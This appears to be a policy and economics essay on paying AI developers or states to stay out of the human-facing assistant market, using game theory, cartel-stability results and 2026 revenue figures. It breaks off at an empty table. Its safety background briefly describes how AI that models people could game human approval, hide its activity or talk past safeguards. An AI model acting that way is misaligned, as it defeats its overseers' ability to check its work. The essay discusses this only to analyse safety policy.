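# Paying AI Developers and States to Stay Out of the Human-Facing AI Market

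## Why developers would need paying to stay out of the assistant market

Most people who use AI encounter it in products that interact with them directly, such as assistants that answer questions and run errands, companion chatbots, and advertising tailored to what they have typed. Developers can also build AI that doesn't need to interact with the public, such as systems that design proteins. Some safety researchers think developers should put much more effort into systems that know little about people, because they expect such systems to be easier to check and less able to manipulate anyone.

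A developer that stayed out of the assistant market entirely would build *technical-only AI*, meaning AI sold only for science and engineering tasks and built without detailed models of people. It would sell protein designs to drug companies, candidate materials to manufacturers, circuit layouts to chip firms and proofs to mathematicians. It would give up the *human-facing AI market*, which covers all sales of AI products that converse with, advise, persuade or act for people. Its *forgone profit* is what it would have earned there, net of costs. Several developers or states might agree to stay out together, in a *restraint agreement*. But those who kept the agreement would leave customers for anyone who broke it, so they may need to be paid to keep it.

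### The case for AI that does not model people

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) is an early statement of the safety argument. A human model, as they use the term, is whatever a system learns about what people want or how they think, whether from stated preferences, observed behaviour, expressions of approval or imitation. Much safety research involves building such models on purpose, because a system has to learn what its users want. Kumar and Garrabrant worry that this knowledge makes it harder for users to check the system's work.

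Their example is an AI that designs the mass transit network of a new city. Engineers first run it on invented city data, and it returns sensible-looking plans with supporting metrics and arguments. If the system knows a lot about transit and little about people, a plan that looks good is probably good. If it has also learned what people approve of, the plan may look good partly because of that knowledge, and the engineers have only their own approval to judge it by. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers, whose score becomes a worse measure of how well they know the subject as it rises. Even without human models, engineers who keep rejecting odd-looking plans and rebuilding the system will gradually select for plans that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider that pressure weaker because it acts between versions of the system and not inside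 each one.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If an error in its construction pushes a system to hide its activity or talk its way past a safeguard, knowing what people overlook makes it better able to do so. Getting the sign of an objective wrong is probably less terrible when the objective concerns puzzles than when it concerns human welfare. Hostile parties could also try to coerce an AI that cares about people's values by threatening what people value. More speculatively, a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-seeking humans might develop goal-seeking parts, though they expect this last risk to add little.

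They do not call these arguments decisive, and they acknowledge the drawbacks. It is hard to specify a useful task without reference to people. A transit system is for people, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. Some work may simply go better when the system reproduces parts of human thinking. Even with a superb theorem prover, people would still have to work out how to use theorems to bring about a good future. Another objection is that an AI ignorant of people could do little to help researchers make other AI systems follow human intentions, while the technology it produced might make those other systems easier to build. Close supervision of a system's reasoning also tends to teach the system about its supervisors, so a strict ban on human models would rule out a kind of oversight that might make the system safer.

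Paying a developer to leave the assistant market could buy the public little of the safety that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. A language model learns about people from the text in its training data, and it would keep that knowledge if the firm gave up the assistant market but ran the same model behind a chip-design service. To provide the safety, the developer has to change what it trains on, and Kumar and Garrabrant think it should make that choice early in the design.

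Scientist AI, a more recent proposal, would keep knowledge of people in the system, though it can sound like the same idea. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. They argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act to be dangerous. Scientist AI would have intelligence, but no goals and very limited means to act. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the latest formal statement of the design, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want the predictor to be able to model other agents' planning and deception. Its safety is supposed to come from a training process that never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. Ordinary text enters the data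 as a record that somebody claimed something, which the predictor must explain but need not imitate.

Kumar and Garrabrant would remove an AI's knowledge of people, while Bengio's group would remove its goals, and the commercial implications are quite different. A Scientist AI could in principle answer the public's questions about medicine or law, although it would presumably make a poor companion because nobody trained it to please its users. The 2025 paper lists the system's main uses as scientific research, checking the actions of other AIs and work on safer successors. Bengio's group also acknowledges that a user could have the system write tailored propaganda, a danger that an AI without human models should mostly lack. The group briefly discusses narrow systems that know one medical or scientific domain, which are closer to technical-only AI and which developers might operate safely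 if their capabilities stay limited enough. Removing knowledge of people would mean leaving the human-facing market more or less entirely, so it is the proposal that would require large payments to developers.

### Two developers and one temptation

In this example, developers A and B each have a technical business worth 4. The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary. The human-facing market would add 6 to the profit of a developer that had it alone, or 3 to each if they competed for it. Selling assistants also creates risks for both developers, since a disaster, or the public reaction to one, may also hurt a firm that stayed out. The example sets this harm at 4 for each developer if one of them sells assistants and 5 if both do, assuming that the first seller creates most of the danger. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

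| | B abstains | B sells assistants |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A sells assistants** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do better if both abstain than if both sell. But A does better by selling whatever B does: it gets 6 instead of 4 if B abstains, and 2 instead of 0 if B sells. B faces the same choice, so both sell and each gets 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a label journalists now apply to the whole frontier industry, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

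If the shared harm is 3 higher, at 7 with one seller and 8 with two, selling alone yields 3. Abstaining together yields 4, so neither developer wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. But if the other sells, abstaining yields −3 and selling yields −1, so each would rather sell too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt, or a trust dilemma. Either both abstain or both sell, depending on how confident each is that the other will abstain. With these numbers, a developer should abstain if it thinks the chance that the other will abstain is above two thirds.

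Which game the developers are in matters a good deal. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat safe development as a collective action problem and consider the stag hunt the easier kind to solve. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma. They think the danger of war, of losing control of the system and of domestic power grabs is so great that a state confident of its rival's restraint would hold back too. But even modest doubt can lead a state to build. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and a 20% chance that China builds it if the United States does not. If the United States rates the two outcomes as equally bad, it builds. *Against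 racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the prisoner's dilemma reading, partly because one side's racing makes its opponent more likely to race.

Whether developers would hold back without payment depends largely on the size of the danger they share. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a model where two firms choose how fast to develop AI and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Among the strategies they compare, only racing is stable when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, the firms may settle into either racing or holding back, and at high risk, racing is no longer stable.

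There is also a less convenient possibility. If the shared harm is only 1 with one seller and 2 with two, then both developers get 5 when both sell, which beats the 4 from abstaining together. They have no dilemma. The public might still want them out of the market, but the developers would have no common interest in leaving. This could easily be the real situation, because only harm that lands on the developers, and that they believe in, counts in the table. Askell and colleagues point out that much of the harm from AI is likely to fall on third parties, and that companies will tend to underinvest in preventing it for that reason. (They assume purely profit-driven companies as a kind of worst case, which they do not find realistic. Staff and executives who care about the outcome would push the payoffs towards abstaining.)

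### Punishment, rules and payment

In the prisoner's dilemma table, either a fine of more than 2 for selling assistants or a payment of more than 2 for abstaining would make both developers abstain. The amount is the same because each developer cares only about the difference in payoff between its two choices.

Fines and payments differ in other ways. A fine has to come from someone with power over the developer, and a foreign firm or sovereign state may be beyond their reach. But if the threat of a fine works, nobody has to pay it. A payment requires no authority over the recipient, which is its main advantage between states, but the payer must keep paying for as long as the restraint lasts. A binding rule removes the option of selling. If neither developer can lawfully sell assistants, and both obey, only the top left cell of the table remains. A rule also deals with the problem of confidence,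 provided each developer expects the authorities to enforce it against the other. In practice the three approaches overlap, because rules need penalties to back them and a legislature can attach compensation to a ban.

Promises cost less than any of these, and sometimes they may be enough. Katzke and Futerman suggest conditional commitments, in which A promises to abstain if B does. In an assurance game, B can believe this fairly easily, since A has no reason to break its promise while B abstains. But in a prisoner's dilemma, A would rather sell once B has left the market, so something other than the promise has to stop it.

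Any payment for restraint has to meet two conditions. The *joining condition*, which economists call a participation constraint, is that a party must be at least as well off inside the agreement as outside it. The *compliance condition*, which they call incentive compatibility, is that a member must gain nothing by breaking the agreement, secretly or openly. A payment can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, a developer might join for the money and then sell assistants through a subsidiary. The two-developer table also leaves out any *outsider*, a firm or state that has not joined and may enter the market that the members left, where it can win more customers the more fully the members comply.

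### Who might pay

A *side payment* is a transfer of money, access or some other benefit in return for agreement or continued restraint. The money could come from other developers, taxpayers, foreign states or future profits.

Developers could pay one another through *revenue pooling*, in which members put part of their revenue, profit or equity into a common fund and split it according to a fixed rule. A firm that gave up a popular assistant could then share in the earnings of a firm whose business had always been scientific.

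Taxpayers could compensate developers directly or make technical work more profitable. They could do the latter through an *advance market commitment*, a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it to a set standard. Governments already fund a related kind of AI. LawZero (2026), the organisation through which Bengio is developing Scientist AI, announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to its work. That money helps build an alternative rather than persuade an existing company to drop a product, but it might still reduce what companies would need to be paid to hold back. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will find it easier to agree on regulation if they can get many of AI's benefits by safer means.

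A foreign state might pay because it expects to suffer from what another country's firms sell. It could offer cash or *benefit sharing*, which means giving others access to AI's economic or social benefits through resources, access to models, or profits.

Future profits are the most tempting source of money, since using them costs nobody anything today. Under a *windfall clause*, an AI firm commits in advance to give away a share of its profits above a very high threshold. But a firm that has given up the human-facing market is less likely to reach that threshold, so anyone relying on the promise depends on the profits of its technical business alone.

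### From slowing down to leaving a market

Nearly all published work on restraint in AI is about slowing or limiting frontier development in general. Applying it to leaving a market requires inference, and some of those inferences are weak.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that race for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In the calibrated example, the labs take 18 months to pass through a stage of development that would take 69 months under a common rule. If only one lab slows to the coordinated pace, the others slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under the common rule. A single firm's withdrawal from the assistant market would probably work at least as badly, since its customers could go straight to its rivals.

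In Gan's model, each lab divides its computing power between research and serving customers, with a fixed amount for safety. Any computing power it takes out of research goes to serving customers, but income from them plays no part in the payoff that drives the race. A lab that slows down therefore keeps its current business but risks losing the prize, whereas one that leaves the human-facing market loses current business and may go on racing in everything else. That loss recurs every year, while a lab that slows down temporarily only postpones some of its gains. So estimates of what it would take to slow a lab are a poor guide to what it would take to buy one out of the assistant market.

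Some of the monitoring might be easier. Fudenberg and Koh find that holding back is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time before deploying it. No firm can sell an assistant to millions of people in secret, so other members would soon notice that breach. Secretly training a model on human conversation is much harder to detect, and if Kumar and Garrabrant are right, much of the danger comes from that training.

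## How large a payment must be, and when it prevents defection

In the prisoner's dilemma table, a payment of more than 2 kept both developers out of the assistant market. That table describes a single decision, but a real agreement would run for years, and members who saw a rival break it could return to the market themselves. Besides the conditions for joining and compliance, outsiders must have nothing to gain by entering the market, and the payers must be willing to pay.

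Suppose each member receives *t* a year. It would earn the same from its technical business whether or not it joined, so those earnings don't affect the comparison.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | The payment at least matches what the firm would earn by refusing to join, *u* | *t* ≥ *u* |
| Compliance | Collecting the payment for ever is worth at least as much as breaking the agreement, *W* | *t*/*r* ≥ *W* |
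| No profitable entry | An outsider's profits in the abandoned market, *E*, do not exceed its cost of getting in, *K* | *E* ≤ *K* |
| Budget | All the payments plus the cost of monitoring, *M*, come to no more than the payers think restraint is worth, *B* | sum of *t* + *M* ≤ *B* |

Here *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return a firm expects on its money. At 10%, 110 due in a year is worth 100 today, and 1 a year forever is worth 10 today. *W*, *E* and *K* are present values, and the other amounts are yearly.

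Paying members encourages only joining and compliance. It does not deter outsiders, and it uses up the budget. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, lists states that stay outside and secret state projects inside member countries among the ways the treaty could fail. Against open violators, it relies on proliferation controls and enforcement rather than payment.

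A deal that meets the budget condition can also fail because the payers free-ride on one another. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, a study of environmental treaties, objects that models of transfers between states neglect free-riding by the parties to the transfer. Suppose four governments each value restraint at 25 a year and the firms want 68. Any three could cover the bill, so each can hope to leave payment to the others. If two refuse to pay, the other two value restraint at only 50 between them, and the deal fails.

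### Why each exit makes the market more tempting

Economists first worked out when such agreements are stable by studying cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms in which *k* form a cartel. The cartel holds back output to raise the price, and the remaining firms sell as much as they like at that price. Let π<sub>d</sub>(*k*) be a member's profit and π<sub>c</sub>(*k*) an outsider's. The cartel is *internally stable* if π<sub>c</sub>(*k* − 1) ≤ π<sub>d</sub>(*k*), so that a member who left would earn no more outside the smaller cartel. It is *externally stable* if π<sub>d</sub>(*k* + 1) ≤ π<sub>c</sub>(*k*), so that an outsider would gain nothing by joining.

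Outsiders always earn more than members in this model. With a finite number of firms, there is still always a cartel size that passes both tests, because a firm that leaves lowers the price it will then sell at. But the stable cartel can be small. In an example from d'Aspremont and colleagues, the only stable cartel has three firms in any industry of four or more. Applied to an industry of ten, the example gives members about 2.3% more than their competitive profit and outsiders about 4.7% more. They cite the economist George Stigler's earlier remark that firms encourage a merger's promoter in almost every way except by taking part.

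Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, apply the same two tests to states that might cut pollution, and also find that stable groups are generally small. Their earlier paper, *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993), shows that members can use their gains from cooperation to pay other states to join, in some cases bringing in every state. But the paying members must commit themselves to staying, since otherwise they would be tempted to leave as well. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, is more pessimistic about what treaties can achieve when no third party can enforce them.

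A firm that agrees to leave the assistant market is in a worse position than a cartel member, because it earns nothing there, while a cartel member goes on selling at a higher price. Suppose that three firms earn 20 each when all of them sell, that two would earn 30 each, and that one alone would earn 50. A payer could persuade the first firm to leave for 20 while the others are still selling. Once the others have left too, the first firm could return and earn 50, so a payment of 20 is no longer enough to keep it out. Barrett describes the same effect in environmental treaties, where a state gains most from free-riding when all the others are cooperating.

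The joining condition therefore depends on what a firm expects to happen if it refuses. If it expects the other two to leave the market anyway, refusing is worth 50 a year. If its refusal would end the whole agreement, refusing is worth only 20. Carraro and Siniscalco generally assume that the others stay in the agreement, and they contrast this with "coalition unanimity", in which one departure ends it. Under unanimity, any agreement that leaves every member better off than no agreement is also stable. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts the pessimistic view that only small coalitions are stable with the view that all the states concerned can form a stable group. A payer could cut the joining price from 50 to 20 with an agreement that takes effect only if all three firms sign and lapses if one withdraws, provided the firms believe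 it would lapse.

### Three firms, worked through

In open competition, the same three firms would earn a combined 60 a year, more than the 50 a lone seller would earn, because their assistants suit different customers. If all three have left and nobody would respond to a breach, any one of them could return and earn 50 a year indefinitely, so each needs 50 a year to stay out. The total is 150 a year, two and a half times what the industry would have earned in competition. It is so high because the payer must pay every firm what a lone seller would earn, although only one of them could ever be the lone seller.

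Now suppose the other two firms return to the market one year after a breach. The firm that broke the agreement earns 50 in the first year and 20 a year after that. The first year's profit is worth 50/1.1 = 45.5 today. The later profits are worth 200 at the end of the first year, or 200/1.1 = 181.8 today. The total is 227.3, which is equivalent to a yearly payment of a tenth of that, or 22.7. Together, the three firms need about 68 a year.

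That is far less than 150, but it still exceeds the 60 the industry would have earned. Even if rivals could return the instant anyone cheated, each firm would want the 20 it could earn in open competition. So unless the firms have some other reason to stay out, a payer must pay at least the market's entire competitive profit every year for as long as the agreement lasts.

The payment must be larger if the other firms take longer to return. If they take *L* years, each firm needs 20 + 30 × (1 − 1.1<sup>−*L*</sup>) a year. This assumes that a firm loses its payments as soon as it cheats. A firm that sold through a disguised subsidiary might keep collecting them until its rivals noticed. Each firm would then need 20 + 50 × (1.1<sup>*L*</sup> − 1) a year.

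| Years until rivals return | Each firm needs, if payments stop at the breach | All three | Each firm needs, if payments continue until rivals return | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 60 | 20.0 | 60 |
| 1 | 22.7 | 68 | 25.0 | 75 |
| 2 | 25.2 | 76 | 30.5 | 92 |
| 5 | 31.4 | 94 | 50.5 | 152 |

The example also assumes that the cheat loses its advantage as soon as the others return, but users could stay much longer with an assistant that remembers them. If the cheat went on earning 30 a year instead of 20, each firm would need 31.8 a year and the three together about 95. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms, a firm that develops at full speed while its rival can't see it gains a lasting lead. When the shared danger is moderate, the prospect of a renewed race no longer deters cheating if the rival's delay in seeing it exceeds a critical length, *L*\*.

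How long rivals take to return to the market depends partly on how faithfully they have kept the agreement. A firm that has disbanded its product team and deleted its user data will need longer than one that has kept everything ready. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar problem for agreements that states enforce through restrictions built into AI chips. If one state has secretly learned to bypass the restrictions, the other may need a long time to disable them on its own chips, while the cheating state's lead grows. A payer might reasonably let members keep some capacity to return, even though that capacity also makes cheating easier.

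The other two might not return at all. While the payer keeps giving them 22.7 each, they have little reason to re-enter a market that would yield 20 each with three sellers. For the threat of their return to work, the contract has to stop everyone's payments when one firm cheats, which punishes the two that kept their word. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* why threats like this are often hard to believe. Punishing a cheat usually hurts the punisher too, and the parties can renegotiate afterwards. With three or more parties, a treaty that no outsider can enforce may be unable to sustain full cooperation. Barrett argues that compensation can make every state better off than it would be without a deal, but that by itself it has almost no effect on how much cooperation states can sustain.

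In the AI case, the payer's willingness to stop paying the other firms after one starts selling would depend on how much danger each extra seller adds. If the first seller creates most of the danger, as in the earlier two-developer example, keeping the other two out adds little safety, and the payer can stop paying them without much regret. If every seller adds a lot of danger, the payer will want to preserve what is left of the agreement, and a firm thinking of cheating can count on that.

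Monitoring has to come out of the same budget. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) studies two states that agree to pause AI development and must pay to watch each other. In the worked example, each gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1 from a race and 3.2 from an advance that the other fails to answer. Neither will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to remove the weaker state's incentive to cheat, because cheating then yields 2.5 on average, the same as complying. Cheating would still succeed 68% of the time, so this may be too little protection if one success could be disastrous. Both states' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme would catch up faster and leave less time to respond. The states therefore need more monitoring as the pause goes on, and after 18.9 months it costs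 more than they gain from the agreement. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. If computing power shortened the time to launch a commercial assistant in the same way, the payments in the three-firm example would have to allow for quicker breaches as well as quicker responses.

To test the condition on entry, suppose a fourth firm that never signed could have the market to itself for a year, after which the three members would return and each of the four would earn 15 a year. The fourth firm's profits would be worth (50 + 150)/1.1, or about 182, so it would stay out only if building and launching an assistant cost more than that. If it could rely on the members never to return, its profits would be worth 500. An outsider that can start from a freely downloadable model may face little barrier to entry.

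### Lump sums, escrow and bonds

Whether a payment prevents defection depends on its timing and conditions as well as its size. If the payer gave each firm 227 at the start with no further conditions, every firm would be willing to join, but any of them could enter the market the next day and gain another 227. With yearly instalments, a firm that defects can lose its future payments. Paying at the end of each year, after an inspection, also prevents a firm from collecting for a year in which it cheated, which accounts for the difference between 22.7 and 25 in the table.

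Instalments also put the firm at risk, because the payer could cut the payments after the firm has dismantled its assistant business and can't quickly rebuild it. An escrow account reduces this risk because an independent custodian holds the money and releases it under rules that neither side can change alone. A fund of 227 per firm, earning 10%, would produce the 22.7 a year indefinitely. The payer would need 682 at the start for all three firms, which is much harder to raise than 68 a year.

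Firms can also put up money of their own. Suppose each deposits a bond of 30 that pays it the normal 10% interest, and forfeits the bond if it breaks the agreement. A firm that cheated for a year would earn 30 more than in open competition, then lose the 30 it had deposited. The bond cancels the gain from cheating, so the payment each firm needs falls from 22.7 to 20. A larger bond can't reduce the payment further, because a firm that can earn 20 by refusing to join won't accept less. If rivals needed two years to return, the bond would have to be 63. The bond must pay interest because, in an agreement with no end date, interest is all the firm ever gets back from it. Without interest, the bond would just be a joining fee and wouldn't deter cheating.

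Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, proposes deposits of this kind for developers of highly capable AI, held in escrow or as catastrophe bonds. A developer that released a system without independent safety certification would lose its deposit whether or not any harm followed. The penalty is tied to release because nobody could collect it after a catastrophe. In a two-player, winner-take-all model, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from a catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much, though a smaller deposit would still discourage unsafe release. A bond against entering the assistant market can be far smaller, because it only has to offset a commercial gain.

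If inspectors make mistakes, a bond raises the payment an honest firm needs to join. A firm with a 5% risk each year of wrongly losing a bond of 30 would want another 1.5 a year. With a bond of 60 it would want another 3, and the payer would do better with no bond at all. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a draft that the forum LessWrong rejected, works through the same trade-off for fines. The draft carries no authority, but it is easy to check that heavier penalties deter honest applicants as well as cheats, whereas more accurate detection deters only cheats.

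A clawback clause lets the payer recover what it paid during a breach. Its value is the difference between the two cases in the table. With a five-year delay, it would reduce the payment each firm needs from 50.5 to 31.4. But the firm may have spent the money or moved it out of reach of the payer's courts, so money still in escrow is generally a better safeguard.

Part of the payment can be in kind. Carraro and Siniscalco suggest linking an environmental treaty to cooperation on technology whose benefits states can withhold from non-members. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes an intermediary that would arrange for rival labs to share computing power, data and designs, and charge a fee that funds safety research. A lab could cheat by dealing directly with a partner it met through the intermediary, which would save it half the fee.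 The intermediary would then exclude it from later deals. In Kapelko's model, this deters cheating if the lost deals are worth more than the saving. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lost deals are worth nine times one period's benefit. The threat of exclusion is weak while few labs take part. In the three-firm example, members-only benefits worth 2.7 a year to each firm would cover the gap between a cash payment of 20 and the 22.7 it needs, but benefits that non-members also receive would not help to cover it.

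### When the market outgrows the payment

Now suppose the market grows, so that all the profits in the example rise by 5% a year, and rivals still return one year after a breach. A firm that breaks the agreement at the start earns 50 in the first year and 21 in the second, rising by 5% a year after that. The profits after the first year are worth 420 at the end of that year, so breaking the agreement is worth 470/1.1, or about 427 today. A payment that starts at 21.4 and also rises by 5% a year is worth the same.

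A fixed payment of 22.7 is enough for the first two years, when the firm needs 21.4 and then 22.4 to stay in the agreement. In the third year it needs 23.6, so it does better by breaking the agreement. From the fourth year on, the firm would earn more even from open competition than from the fixed payment. A payment of 50 would keep the firm in the agreement for 18 years, after which it would again do better by breaking it. If profits doubled each year, as they might for a while in a young market, the firm could earn 40 from open competition in the second year, well above the 22.7 payment.

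It would be hard to make the payment rise automatically with the profits a firm gives up, because nobody can observe those profits once every member has left the market. The payer could index the payment to the sales of a firm outside the agreement, but members would then receive more as the agreement failed. The payer could instead use the member's own technical revenue, but that may grow at a very different rate from the profits it gives up. Renegotiating the terms every few years would avoid the need for an index, but would give every firm a new chance to threaten to leave each time.

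### Holdouts, threats and hidden profits

Suppose restraint is worth 100 a year to the payer and the agreement takes effect only if all three firms sign. If two of them accept 22.7 each, the third can ask for up to 54.5, because the payer would still rather agree than lose the deal. But all three can reason this way, and if each demands 54.5, the total is about 164, which is more than restraint is worth to the payer, so there is no agreement. Dropping the requirement that everyone sign would help very little, since a firm left alone in the market could earn 50 and would want that much to leave.

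A rule that every firm gets the same payment gives the payer a better defence against holdouts. Granting one firm 54.5 would mean granting it to all three, which the firms know the payer can't afford. The most a holdout could extract is a third of the payer's 100, or 33.3. The rule is crude when the firms differ in size, but it makes the payer's refusal of an extravagant demand much more believable.

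Payment also attracts firms that would otherwise never have entered. An income of 22.7 a year is worth 227 today, so a company might spend 100 on a prototype assistant just to be bought out. Similarly, under carbon credit schemes, some chemical plants made extra waste gas to be paid for destroying it. The payer could restrict payment to firms that were already selling assistants before negotiations began. That removes the incentive to build such prototypes, but later entrants would be unpaid and free to sell, so the payer would need something other than money to keep them out.

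Even in honest negotiations, each firm knows its own prospects better than the payer does. Suppose the three firms would earn 10, 20 and 30 in open competition, still 60 in all, and ignore the extra needed to prevent cheating. If the payer knew these figures, it could offer each firm its own amount. If it knows only the average and offers everyone 20, the firm that would earn 30 refuses and then has the market to itself. To get all three, the payer has to offer 30 each, or 90 in all. Governments sometimes deal with hidden costs by inviting bids and accepting the lowest, but that works poorly here because the payer needs every firm, including the one that asks for the most. Audited past profits would help the payer estimate what each firm would earn, but they may be a poor guide in a market that is growing quickly.

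### Whether fear of catastrophe lowers the price

All these calculations assume that firms care only about profit. A developer that fears a disaster also values its rivals' restraint, and might accept a much smaller payment. Suppose each firm expects to lose 10 a year, in money or in anything else it cares about, if anyone sells assistants. Breaking the agreement would cause that loss, so the payment each firm needs falls from 22.7 to 12.7. The total is then about 38, well below the industry's competitive profit. A firm that expected to lose 22.7 or more would need no payment.

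*Against racing to AGI* applies similar reasoning to states. It argues that a race is dangerous even for its winner, and that governments would have good reason to cooperate if they understood this. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is great enough, firms can sustain restraint no matter how long a rival could hide its progress.

Tan reaches the opposite conclusion, that a larger shared catastrophe does nothing to slow a race. In Tan's model, a developer chooses between releasing a system first and letting its rival do so. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the choice, however large it is. Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race when a developer thinks its own release is more likely to be safe than its rival's. If it puts those chances at 90% and 80%, and expects to lose 100 in a catastrophe, going first reduces its expected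 loss from 20 to 10.

Tan's model and the three-firm example disagree mostly because they differ on whether a developer's own restraint prevents the disaster. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and a rival will release a system anyway, so restraint doesn't prevent it. In the three-firm example, every firm has left the market, so a breach would bring the danger back. Fear of the disaster should therefore reduce the payment needed for an agreement that covers every capable developer. It should reduce the payment much less if a capable outsider keeps selling, since members would then face most of the danger whatever they did. The outsider's sales would also tempt members to defect by showing that the market still exists, which raises the payment further.

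A payer would also have trouble getting worried firms to reveal that they would accept less. A firm that admits it is worried can expect a lower offer, so it has reason to sound confident during negotiations. If the payer has to give every firm the same amount, that amount must be enough for the least worried firm. With two firms that would accept 12.7 and one that wants 22.7, all three get 22.7, and the total is still 68.

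## What the human-facing AI market is worth

The previous example used invented earnings for its three firms. The best figures for real firms come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude and first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Together they were taking in about $118 billion a year by the end of September, and investors valued them at about $2.75 trillion. How much of that a payer would have to match depends on which products the firms give up and whether they want compensation for current earnings or expected future earnings.

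### Where the market ends

A restraint agreement could define the market in at least three ways. The *consumer boundary* includes chatbots for the public, companions, and the advertising that runs inside them. The *workplace boundary* adds assistants that draft a company's emails, summarise its meetings or answer its customers. The *broad boundary* covers everything that relies on understanding people. This may well include coding agents, because they work from instructions in ordinary language, infer what the programmer meant and explain their work in prose. Kumar and Garrabrant would presumably count much of what a coding agent has learned as a human model.

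*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cornered the corporate market with its coding tools, so Anthropic has the most at stake in whether coding counts as technical work. If it does, Anthropic could join a restraint agreement and keep much of its business. Otherwise, it would have to give up nearly everything it sells. Exempting coding would make the agreement far cheaper but less safe, since the exempt firms would go on training models on human language.

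Sales to other businesses make any of these boundaries hard to enforce. A developer could stop selling assistants and still rent its models to companies that build them. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly half its revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue that year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. A developer could similarly fail to notice a customer quietly running a companion service.

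### What OpenAI and Anthropic take in

OpenAI ended September 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Annualised revenue is the sales of a short recent period scaled up to a year. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, had reported a higher figure of almost $70 billion.

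The two numbers reflect different accounting, as Mills explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. OpenAI had given investors the larger number so they could compare the company with Anthropic. Both figures are useful for setting a payment, because the $50 billion is closer to what OpenAI would lose and the $70 billion is closer to what OpenAI and its partners would lose combined. The partners may also want to be paid if they have to stop reselling.

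OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $6.7 billion in the second. That is equivalent to $40 billion a year, which understates the annual rate by the end of the quarter because sales were rising quickly.

Businesses now bring in more than half of OpenAI's revenue. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that consumers and businesses contributed about equally early in the year. If the split was still equal in July, and business sales then doubled while total revenue grew by 70% (roughly the growth rates Mills gave in September), businesses would now account for 59%. Consumers therefore probably account for 40% to 50%, or $20 billion to $25 billion a year.

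Very little of that is advertising. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and in August it said they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2% of its total revenue. Companion apps bring in even less. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated in 2025 that they would make around $120 million that year through app stores, though this leaves out subscriptions bought on the web and any companionship people get from general chatbots.

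Anthropic's figures come from its S-1, the registration document a company files before selling shares in the United States. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and around 250 had spent more than $10 million. Anthropic has no advertising business.

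Ordinary office use probably makes up a modest part of this. People who use Anthropic's enterprise product for something other than coding bring in less than $75 a month each on average, according to the S-1 figure reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). A million of them would bring in less than $900 million a year. The bigger unknown is how much Anthropic earns from companies that build their own customer-facing assistants on its models.

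Dividing the two firms' revenue takes some guesswork. Suppose that consumers bring in 40% to 50% of OpenAI's revenue and 5% to 15% of Anthropic's, and that workplace assistants account for 10% to 50% of what each earns from businesses. The consumer share for Anthropic and the workplace share for both are assumptions.

| Boundary | Annual revenue, low case | Annual revenue, high case |
|---|---|---|
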